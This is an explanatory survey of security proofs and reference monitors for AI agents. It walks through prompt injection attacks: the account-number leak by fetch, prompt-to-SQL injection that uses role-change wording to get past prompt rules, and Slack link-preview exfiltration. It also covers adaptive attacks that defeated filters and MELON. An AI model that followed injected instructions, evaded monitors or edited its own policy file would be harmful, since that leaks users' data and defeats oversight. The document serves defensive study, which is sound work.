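# Provable security for hybrid systems that combine AI components with conventional software

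## Hybrid systems and what a security proof covers

Provable security means supporting a claim about a system's security with a mathematical proof. Cryptographers and the builders of a few operating systems have done this for decades. It is harder for a hybrid system because the AI components learned their behaviour through training, and nobody wrote that behaviour down.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, use "hybrid system" for a system in which foundation models interact with symbolic software. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Symbolic software is explicit code, such as a database, an interpreter or a mail client. Guo and colleagues treat "AI agent" as another name for the same thing, but it helps to distinguish the two because some systems that are not agents pose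 the same difficulty for a security proof. For example, a small neural network that steers a car is not a foundation model and calls no software tools. Here, a hybrid system is any system in which a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training, interacts with a conventional component, which a programmer wrote as code. An agent is a hybrid system in which a language model chooses or carries out calls to software tools.

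Control engineers use "hybrid system" differently, to mean a system that combines discrete control software with continuous physical motion. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) gives cars, trains and airplanes as examples. A train with a hand-written brake controller is hybrid in this sense even if it has no learned components, but an email assistant with a learned component is not, because it doesn't control physical motion.

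An email assistant is probably the most familiar hybrid system. A language model reads messages and decides what to do about them, and an ordinary mail client sends the mail. In a database chatbot, a language model turns the user's question into a query, and the database runs whatever query it receives. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a car with noisy sensors travelling along a straight road in a cross-wind. At fixed intervals, the car's software uses a neural network to determine how to adjust its course. In all three systems, conventional code acts on the output of a component that has no complete written description.

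### Alice's assistant

Alice has an assistant that can read her mail, look up her account number, fetch web pages and send mail. She asks it to summarise an email that an attacker wrote. One line of the email is an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with Alice's account number added to the end of the address. This scenario is the Leaky Summariser from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), with the ability to send mail added from neighbouring examples.

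To complete the task, the assistant looks up the account number, reads the email and shows Alice a summary. Once the assistant has read the email, the attacker's text is in the language model's context, the material the model works from. The model may treat the attacker's line as though Alice had typed it. If it does, the assistant calls the fetch tool before writing the summary, and the attacker's server receives a request with the account number in the address. The server doesn't need to send back a page for the attack to work. The assistant then finishes the summary, and Alice may notice nothing.

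The conventional components all worked as their programmers intended. The mail client delivered a message, and the fetch tool fetched a page. The attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in untrusted data (any content that an attacker may have written). This is one of several ways an attack can cross between learned and conventional components.

### The parts of a security proof

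A proof that Alice's account number cannot reach the attacker starts with a mathematical description of the system. Dongol represents the task as a list of three commands and the assistant's memory as a function that gives each variable a value. The description leaves out the network's weights and represents the language model by two choices: which pieces of text it treats as instructions, and at which steps it obeys them. A theorem that holds for every combination of these choices therefore holds for every language model that the choices can describe, whoever trained it. They cannot describe a language model whose timing depends on the account number itself, and Dongol leaves that case to future work.

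The next step is to specify the attacker's powers. Dongol's attacker writes all the untrusted content and makes both of the language model's choices, a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The attacker cannot change the list of commands, Alice's inputs, or the reference monitor, a small trusted program that allows or denies each action. It also matters what the attacker can see. One attacker sees only the messages that reach it, another can also time them, and another can tell when the monitor has refused a request. A design may be secure against an attacker who only reads messages but still leak information to one who can time them.

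The property has to be exact enough to be true or false of a given run. "Alice's data stays safe" is too vague. "No run contains a web request whose address includes the account number" is exact enough, but it still allows the assistant to leak the number by writing the digits backwards or putting them in an email. Much of the effort in this field goes into finding properties that rule out the harm without listing every form it could take.

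The theorem combines these parts into a claim that, under the stated assumptions, every run of the described system has the property, whatever the attacker does. In the car example, the theorem is that the car stays on the road for a journey of any length, provided that sensor errors stay within 0.25 units and the wind changes by at most 1 in each unit of time. Boyer and colleagues first proved this for a hand-written controller, and Daggitt and colleagues took it up for a neural one. Wind and sensor error take the attacker's place here, and they can vary in any way within those limits. If a gust shifts the wind by 2, the theorem gives no assurance. For simplicity, Daggitt and colleagues model the car as moving in discrete steps, though they note that continuous equations would describe it better. The theorem applies to this stepwise model, and someone has to judge how closely a real car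 resembles it.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a proof to hold for the real system. The best-known example concerns seL4, a microkernel (the small privileged core of an operating system). Its developers proved that its binary code does what its specification describes and nothing more. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users must still trust. The hardware must work as its makers specify, within its operating conditions, and be free of tampering. A layer of assembly code must manage the processor's caches properly. Good hardware also cannot correct a mistaken specification, and Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

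An agent's security usually depends on many components. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that controls what agents may do, and its trusted computing base includes the Python interpreter, the storage backend, the host operating system and the human operator when approving an action. If the operator approves requests without reading them, a trusted component has failed, and any guarantee that relies on the operator's judgement no longer holds.

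Dongol's theorems rest on seven assumptions about deployment, several of which an ordinary product could break by accident:

- The language model must reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor. An agent with an unmonitored browser breaks this assumption.
- A refused request must have no effect that the attacker can see.
- Showing Alice her summary must not load an image from the attacker's server, because the request for the image would itself be a message.
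- A new session must clear everything that the model retains from untrusted content, including any memory that a retrieval system carries over.
- Trusted inputs must come from sources that the attacker cannot write to, so a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations does not qualify.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that including a language model in the trusted computing base undermines the whole approach. They contrast the model with the no-execute bit, a hardware mark that stops a processor from running data as code. Programmers can build on that mark because it works every time. A language model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Nobody can prove that the model will always enforce the rules, and attackers can search systematically for inputs that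 look harmless but produce a violation. They conclude that building provable defences on such a base is challenging and perhaps impossible.

Some designs still put AI components in their trusted computing base. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, includes two classifiers built on language models. One affects which content reaches the agent, and the other affects which actions it may take. The paper lists this as a limitation. It also lists that its guarantees assume a correct policy (the written rules by which a monitor decides) and leave open who should write it. Any theorem about such a system has to assume that the classifiers are right, which is close to what one wanted to prove.

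### What a theorem can claim and a test cannot

Researchers prove several kinds of claims about hybrid systems. The simplest is a rule that no run ever breaks, such as "the assistant never sends mail to anyone outside Alice's contacts". Noninterference means that what an observer sees does not depend on data it must not learn. For example, the attacker's server would receive exactly the same requests if Alice had a different account number. Claims about neural networks usually bound the output, such as that the steering command stays within a given range for every sensor reading within another range. Cryptographers more often bound an attacker's chance of success, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines a security game of this kind for the access controls around an agent.

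A security proof covers every case within its theorem's assumptions, including attacks that nobody has yet invented, whereas a test result covers only the attacks that someone tried. Spotlighting, for example, is a defence that marks untrusted text to stop the model from taking instructions from it. Researchers measured its effectiveness on benchmarks of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues then wrote adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and got past spotlighting and eleven other recent defences. Dongol concludes more generally that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds.

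If a defence stops 99 attempts in 100, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who sends Alice 100 emails gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from the failures should do better. A cryptographer's bound is also a probability, but it holds against every attacker of a stated kind, and users can work out from it how many attempts the system can withstand.

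Tests are still needed to measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, because security proofs do not establish it. A monitor that denies every call is secure in Dongol's sense but useless to Alice.

### The 2025 assessment and what followed

Guo and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found no defence with a provable guarantee for hybrid systems. They gave two reasons why existing proof methods, for conventional software or for machine learning, did not transfer directly. Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of the property to prove, and a neural network does not come with one. The methods that do certify something about a network work only on small models. Researchers had begun to extend certified defences to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, but that work was early and did not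 cover agents. A revised version of the paper, with an expert survey from April to July 2025, still lists the lack of provable defences for agents. Proofs are laborious even without a learned component. Guo and colleagues note that seL4 took tens of years of proof engineers' labour.

They proposed a divide-and-conquer approach, in which verifiers would split the task into sub-goals for the learned and the conventional components, then apply or extend the techniques suited to each. This is sensible, but it leaves open what the sub-goal for the learned component should be. For the car, it could be a range of acceptable steering commands. It is much less clear how to specify "summarises emails and ignores any instructions in them", since a useful assistant must often act on what an email contains.

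Later work has changed the assessment, and it did so by three routes.

Much of the work on agents places restrictions in the conventional code around the language model, which decides which actions take effect. The security theorem is about this code. The proof assumes that the model may do anything within the attacker's stated powers, so the model needs no specification. This also answers the objection from Christodorescu and colleagues, because the model no longer has to be trusted to enforce the rules. Dongol has used this approach to prove or refute the security of 25 small example agents, in about 31,600 lines checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

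Other researchers prove properties of the learned component directly. This works best when the network is small and the requirement is numerical, as with a controller. These researchers avoid the 2025 objections by choosing problems to which the objections do not apply.

One can also join a proof about the network to a proof about the software around it, which is the approach closest to what Guo and colleagues proposed. Daggitt and colleagues did this for the car in four proof assistants, and for a medical device in one of them.

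*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026) finds that agentic AI still lacks formal security models comparable to those of cryptography. It calls for a formal language for agents' behaviour, a model of what adversaries can do, and composition theorems that build a proof about a system of many agents from proofs about its components. Dongol's November paper provides a version of the first two for a single agent that follows a fixed plan, along with a composition theorem that separates the agent's requirements from the monitor's. It does not cover systems of many agents, so the survey's finding still holds for them.

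## How attacks pass between learned and conventional components

Guo and colleagues sort attacks on hybrid systems by direction. Some pass from conventional components to the model, as when a mail client delivers an email with hidden instructions. Others pass from the model to conventional components, as when the model writes a harmful query and a database runs it. Many attacks, including the one on Alice, use both directions in turn.

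### From the email to the leaked account number

In Alice's case, the software around the model adds the body of the email to the context as text, next to her request and the account number. It may also add the sender's address, but only as more text, so nothing in the context forces the model to treat the attacker's words differently from hers.

If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it sends the fetch tool a well-formed call. The tool cannot distinguish this call from one that Alice wanted, and it runs the call with her access rights. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, because it holds authority that the attacker lacks and uses it on the attacker's behalf.

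The leak was possible because the assistant met three conditions: it had access to private data, it read untrusted content, and it could send messages to the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of the three in a session that runs without human approval. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Fogel called both rules helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the conditions. For example, an assistant that cannot send messages out could still delete Alice's mail.

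An attack can also lie dormant. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a scenario in which a forged web request exploits an ordinary flaw in a web application to write hostile text into an agent's long-term memory. The model plays no part until a later session, when it retrieves the text and uses it. A defence that inspects only what arrives during the current task would miss this attack.

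### From a request to a harmful query

The best-studied attack in the second direction is prompt-to-SQL injection. Programs query most databases in SQL, and many companies now connect a language model to a database so that people can ask questions in plain English. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, studied chatbots built with LangChain, a popular framework for this purpose. The framework puts the user's question and a description of the database into a prompt, and the model writes an SQL query. The framework runs the query and gives the results to the model, which writes the answer.

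The target was a small job marketplace built for the study, with one table of users and another of job postings. The chatbot's database connection had full permissions on both tables. With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot generated whatever query the user asked for. An attacker who knew no SQL could get the contents of the user table by asking for them in ordinary English.

Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt. They instructed the model never to change the database, which blocked their first attempt to delete a table but not a reworded request that gave the model a new role. They also instructed it to return only the current user's records, but an attacker could bypass this rule by claiming to be somebody else. Each bypass succeeded in all 20 repetitions. They knew of no way to write a prompt that would be provably secure against every input.

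The attacker doesn't have to talk to the chatbot. In another test, the attacker posted a job advertisement whose description contained instructions for the model. When another user later asked about vacancies, the chatbot retrieved the advertisement and replied that there were none. In a more serious version, the stored text made the chatbot issue further queries, including ones that changed the database, so the attack passed from the database to the model and back.

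Most of these experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models. But testers hired by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) for *Words Become SQL* found the flaw in all five real open-source applications they examined. GPT-4 was harder to manipulate than GPT-3.5, but a determined attacker still succeeded. The paper therefore treats a model's resistance as incidental and not as something to depend on.

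Restrictions in conventional code did better. One of the five applications ran exactly one query per question, which ruled out any attack that needed a second. In at least one application, the code refused all queries that would change the database, which stopped both direct and indirect attempts to write to it. Pedro and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites queries before they run. If the model writes a query for everyone's email address, the tool replaces the user table with a version that contains only the current user's row. Neither refusing writes nor rewriting queries would help against the fake job advertisement, because the query in that attack was harmless and the answer did the damage.

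The same pattern appears wherever software acts on a model's output. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that writes Python programs to answer questions about data. An attacker could prompt it to write a program that raises the attacker's privileges, and the interpreter would run it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examine eight classes of web attack, including ones in which the model's output becomes a system command, a script in a web page or a request to an internal server. They conclude that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that already trusted its input too much, rather than creating the flaw itself.

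They tested this on a demonstration application in which an attacker tries to make the server send requests that it should not. Susceptibility varied substantially across seven models, even though the application and the five attack scenarios stayed the same. Replacing the model can therefore change how likely an attack is to succeed without removing the flaw. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) support the broader point in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*. They compared OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications with a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found a counterpart for nine. The exception was misinformation, which comes from what a model generates rather than from a coding error.

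### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Ordinary SQL injection is decades old, and programmers know how to prevent it. The attack works when a program builds a query by pasting a user's input into a piece of SQL. If the input contains SQL, the database may run it as part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it, such as "find the user whose name is ___", and the database parses this command before it receives the name. Whatever the user types is then treated as a value and cannot become a command, because the database has already fixed the structure of the query.

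This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser determine exactly which characters in a query are commands and which are data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no such grammar. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned to give them weight. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that models did not maintain a usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one.

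Parameterised queries don't prevent prompt-to-SQL injection. They protect a query whose structure a programmer wrote in advance, but a chatbot's model writes the structure as well as the values. When the model produces a command to delete a table, the database parses it correctly and deletes the table.

Users might not want a perfect boundary between instructions and data. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents often need to take instructions from what they read. For example, an agent can learn to use a tool only if the tool's documentation affects its behaviour. An agent summarising a software issue may find that the issue depends on a second one and sensibly summarise both. Whether such a change of course is helpful or harmful depends on how far it goes and where the text that prompted it came from, and an agent usually has no reliable record of the text's origin.

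### Attacks on real products

Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on products that people use. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe one on the chat service DeepSeek. The attacker used a prompt to make the model decode a scrambled string that contained a web page script. DeepSeek's chat page displayed the model's answer without sanitizing it, so the user's browser ran the script, which could read the token that kept the user logged in. The exploitable mistake was in the chat page, since the model had only decoded text.

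Christodorescu and colleagues present eleven case studies of attacks on agents and identify the security principles that each one violated. Attackers extracted data from Microsoft Copilot and secrets from Devin, a coding agent. Both agents had more access than their tasks required, and neither system controlled where private information could go. Copilot also lacked a check on every action. An attack on ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, involved a similar failure of information flow and also exploited the human user as a weak link. Any design whose security proof relies on a person to approve risky actions may share this weakness. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, these attacks did not require sophisticated technical tools.

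Frameworks that connect models to databases have had similar problems. Pedro and colleagues list three entries for such frameworks in the public vulnerability database, the latest from 2025, and note cases in which attackers could get around tools that were supposed to be read-only. They say that public reports of anyone losing a customer database this way remain rare. This may be because companies disclose little, or because such systems are still fairly new. The evidence shows that the attacks work on deployed software, but not how often criminals use them.

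### How AgentDojo measures attacks and defences

Researchers test most of the defences in this field on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces for agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four workplaces, each with its own tools and data. A user task is something a legitimate user might ask for, such as a summary of the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to the attacker's address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, which gives 629 security cases.

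| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages, files) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write it and where the agent will read it while doing the user's task, such as in the body of an email. Once the agent has finished, ordinary code inspects the simulated workplace to check, for example, whether a particular email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

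The benchmark reports three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

If an injection stops the assistant from producing Alice's summary but leaks nothing, the second number falls and the third stays the same.

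Researchers have since extended the benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 pairs of tasks, so results from different versions may not be directly comparable.

A low attack success rate on AgentDojo can reflect the benchmark's design as well as the strength of the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a defence in which the model chooses its tools before it reads any untrusted data, and attack success fell to 7.5%. Many of the user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker's goal involves sending or changing something, so the defence removes the tool that the attacker needs. In 17% of the security cases, however, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack, and the defence would look worse on a benchmark with more such cases. The benchmark also resets the agent between tasks,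 so it cannot test injections that tell the agent to wait until a later task supplies the right tool.

An attack's success also depends heavily on its wording. In the 2024 experiments, one standard injection succeeded in 45.8% of cases against GPT-4o, but in only 23.2% when the same text addressed the user by the wrong name. A system's score against a fixed set of injections is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can rewrite them.

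### Why training and filters give no guarantee

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let the attacker rewrite the attack prompts. They beat twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Two of these, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect only against jailbreaks, while the others deal wholly or mainly with prompt injection.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, all of which followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it works against the defended system, and uses the best attempts to write new ones. The first kind used the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the output. The second trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks. In the third, a language model repeatedly altered earlier attempts, as in a genetic algorithm. The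 fourth was a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 challenges based on AgentDojo.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
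| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. The contestants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with humans, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

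The failures have different explanations. Training teaches a model to resist attacks that resemble its examples, and an attacker can look for ones that do not. A filter is itself a neural network, with the same weakness as the model behind it. Many of the successful injections also looked innocent, such as a note that company policy requires an extra step before the task. A filter strict enough to stop these would block a lot of ordinary business email, and the filters in the study already raised more false alarms than the other defences. (There are also theorems about what filters in general cannot do, which come up later in this report.)

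The title of MELON's paper calls it a "provable defense". MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If both runs make the same tool call, it attributes the call to injected text. The attackers bypassed this check with injected text that tells the model to behave normally if it has been asked for a summary, so the attack takes effect only in the real run. A proof about such a scheme cannot cover a model whose behaviour differs between the two runs in a way that the proof assumes cannot happen.

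Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers considerable advantages. The automated search received a filter's confidence score after each attempt, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Somebody who emails Alice sees none of this. But an attacker can often test attacks on their own copy of the same product, and the 76% success rate against MELON required no knowledge of how it worked. The study shows that these defences have no general guarantee, but Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited part of a larger defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

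The same doubt applies to defences that enforce rules outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues note that most reported results for these defences also come from fixed benchmarks, although researchers have begun adaptive tests of policy monitors.

### What happens over many attempts

Model developers now publish some figures for repeated attacks. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against an adaptive attacker that planted injections in coding environments. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

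If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would reach about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates rise more slowly, which suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others. That helps the owner of a hard target, but it helps a company with thousands of agents less, because an attacker can try them all and needs to succeed only against the easy ones.

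Newer models may well reduce the number of successful attacks in practice, but OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Measured success rates also depend on the attacker. One attack system achieved the 63.0% rate in a hundred attempts, and a better attacker could exceed it in the same number of attempts.

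## Checking every action against a policy

A monitor outside the model checks what the assistant is about to do, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. If a request contains Alice's account number, the monitor applies the same check whether the attacker's email fools the model on the first attempt or the hundredth.

### Anderson's three requirements

The reference monitor comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had to assume that one of them might write a program to take control of the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed to check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

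- It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change the mechanism can change its decisions.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise, nobody can know whether it works in every case.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why GCOS III, an operating system of the time, was insecure. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system handled the program's input and output. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too large to verify.

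A coding agent's monitor is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit its own policy file, and it is not always invoked if the agent can use a browser or built-in tool without being checked. The monitor must also be small, which favours a short program that compares tool calls with written rules over a language model that judges whether a call looks safe.

### One tool call, step by step

In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and the tools. It handles each call as follows:

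1. The model proposes a call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "fetch" and a web address.
2. The monitor reads the call and its own state, a small record of what has happened so far.
3. If the policy permits this call in this state, the tool runs and the monitor updates its state.
4. If not, the tool doesn't run. The monitor can end the session, or return an error message so that the model can try something else.

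*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes this kind of monitor as a security automaton. The automaton has a set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each permitted action. The policy forbids any action for which the rule gives no next state.

A useful policy for Alice's assistant needs only two states. The session starts in the "clean" state and moves to "exposed" when the assistant reads anything that an attacker may have written, and no call moves it back to "clean".

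| Proposed call | Clean | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the account number | allow | allow |
| Read an email | allow, then move to exposed | allow |
| Fetch a web page | allow, then move to exposed | deny |
| Send mail | allow | allow only if Alice named every recipient |
| Show Alice a summary | allow | allow |

In the attack on Alice, the assistant first looks up the account number, and the session stays clean. When it reads the attacker's email, the session becomes exposed. The model then follows the hidden instruction and proposes to fetch the attacker's page, but the monitor denies the call. The attacker's server receives nothing, and Alice still gets her summary. The monitor has to take the list of permitted recipients from Alice's request, because an attacker could add an address to a list taken from the email.

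The theorem is that every sequence of calls that the tools execute satisfies the policy, whatever the model does. The proof is by induction on the number of executed calls. A session with no calls satisfies the policy. If the calls so far satisfy it and the monitor's state records them correctly, the longer sequence also satisfies it, because the next call runs only if the policy permits it in that state. A denied call adds nothing to the sequence. The proof assumes nothing about the model, but it does assume that the monitor meets Anderson's requirements and classifies the tools correctly, for example by treating a shared calendar as untrusted.

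### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a single run of a system and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, which say that some specific bad thing never happens. The monitor observes only one run, so the policy must be a condition that each run meets or fails on its own. It has no information about later steps, so it can't allow a violation on the assumption that they will repair it. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, so every violation must be detectable by then. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

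"No fetching after an untrusted read" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of the fetch. "Alice eventually gets her summary" is not, because an unfinished run could still produce one. Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by a monitor. For example, a monitor cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it cannot stop time from passing.

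Noninterference is defined by comparing several runs, so it is not a safety property. Suppose the assistant fetches page "A" from the attacker's site. If it would have fetched "A" whatever Alice's account number was, the attacker learns nothing from the request. But if it fetches "A" for even numbers and "B" for odd ones, the attacker learns that the number is even. The request for "A" is the same in both cases, so a monitor that observes only this run cannot determine whether the request leaks anything.

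Blocking some runs can even create a leak. Suppose a monitor enforces the rule that no web request may include the account number, which for simplicity has four digits. An attacker could get the assistant to request 10,000 pages, one for each possible number. The monitor would correctly block exactly one request, and the attacker would learn the number by seeing which one was missing.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a safety property stricter than necessary, as Schneider points out. Alice's two-state policy does this. After an untrusted read, the attacker's server receives no web requests, so there are no requests to compare between runs. But the policy also blocks harmless requests. For example, the assistant can't compare two web pages for Alice, because reading the first puts it in the exposed state. Labels on individual pieces of data can let the monitor block fewer harmless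 requests.

Whoever writes the policy also has to identify every way the system can send data. Schneider gives the example of a two-state policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, and warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find.

### Invariant Labs' analyser

*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2024) describes one of these hidden routes, which security researchers already knew about. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback from a spreadsheet and send them the summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. This looks safe because the message goes only to the user. But Slack loads every linked page to show a preview. An attacker can fill in the feedback form with instructions for the agent to add a link to the attacker's server, with the spreadsheet's contents in the address. When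 Slack loads the preview, the server receives the data. The researchers demonstrated this leak in two widely used agent systems, and the providers fixed it.

Their start-up, Invariant Labs, built an analyser that checks each tool call against the session so far, including messages and the outputs of earlier calls. Each rule describes a forbidden pattern, and the analyser searches the session for any match. For the Slack leak, the rule forbids the agent from sending a message with link previews after it has read a Google spreadsheet or document. Like Alice's policy, the rule assumes that anything the agent has read may influence anything it does later. The agent can still send the summary with previews turned off.

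The analyser permits only actions that break none of the rules. This guarantee is strong when a rule depends only on the names, arguments and order of tool calls, but Balunović and colleagues also let rules call arbitrary Python functions, including classifiers that detect personal information or unsafe code. If a classifier fails to recognise somebody's address as personal information, a rule against emailing personal information will not stop the agent from sending it. Another example rule finds secret keys by their opening characters, so it would miss a key written backwards. They supported the analyser with case studies but didn't measure its effect on a benchmark.

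### Policy engines in commercial platforms

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, previewed a policy engine for agents in December 2025. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) announced the full release in March 2026. A gateway intercepts calls between agents and tools and checks them against rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. Once a customer attaches a policy to a gateway, AWS blocks every call that the policy does not explicitly permit.

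Cedar rules are applied to each request separately, so they cannot express Alice's two-state policy, in which whether a request is allowed depends on what the assistant has already read. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives two examples of this limitation. An agent might look up one customer's account and then transfer money to a different one, or place several orders that are each below the approval limit. In August 2026 AWS added Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. A Dogwood rule can require the account number in a transfer to match the one from the lookup, or block a purchase once the session's total reaches a budget.

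A monitor can apply a rule about past actions only to the history available to it. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the session limits what a Dogwood rule can take into account. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, shows why such limits matter with an example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it. If each agent has its own monitor with its own total, both purchases go through. In Sterling's design, a single component with access to the whole state accepts or refuses every proposed change, and he proves that the declared rules hold whatever the agents propose.

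AWS has also added less predictable components to the same layer. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes filters that try to detect prompt injection and sensitive data in the inputs and outputs of tool calls. These filters may stop attacks that the written rules allow, but the theorem about the monitor does not cover whether their classifications are correct.

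### Progent and policies for individual tasks

Alice may want the assistant to email a stranger today, and tomorrow she may want it only to summarise her mail. A single policy that permits both tasks could let an attacker trick the assistant into emailing a stranger while it summarises her mail, and a stricter policy would block some of her work. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) addresses this by having a language model write a policy for each task, which conventional code then enforces.

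A Progent rule specifies a tool, whether to allow or forbid it, and conditions on its arguments. When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the rules that forbid that tool, then the rules that allow it. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call. By default, the agent then receives a message with an explanation of the refusal and a request to try something else.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the language model proposes a new policy that also permits reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model allows posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the agent obeys, Progent blocks the call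 because no rule allows it to send mail.

But the attacker could also try to persuade the policy-writing model to add such a rule. Progent therefore compares every proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If there is none, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Restricting Slack posts to one person would thus need no approval, but allowing mail to the attacker would.

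Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, which means the set of allowed calls never grows without approval. The proof is short because each automatic update keeps the set the same or shrinks it. It does not show that the initial policy was suitable or that the approver made good decisions.

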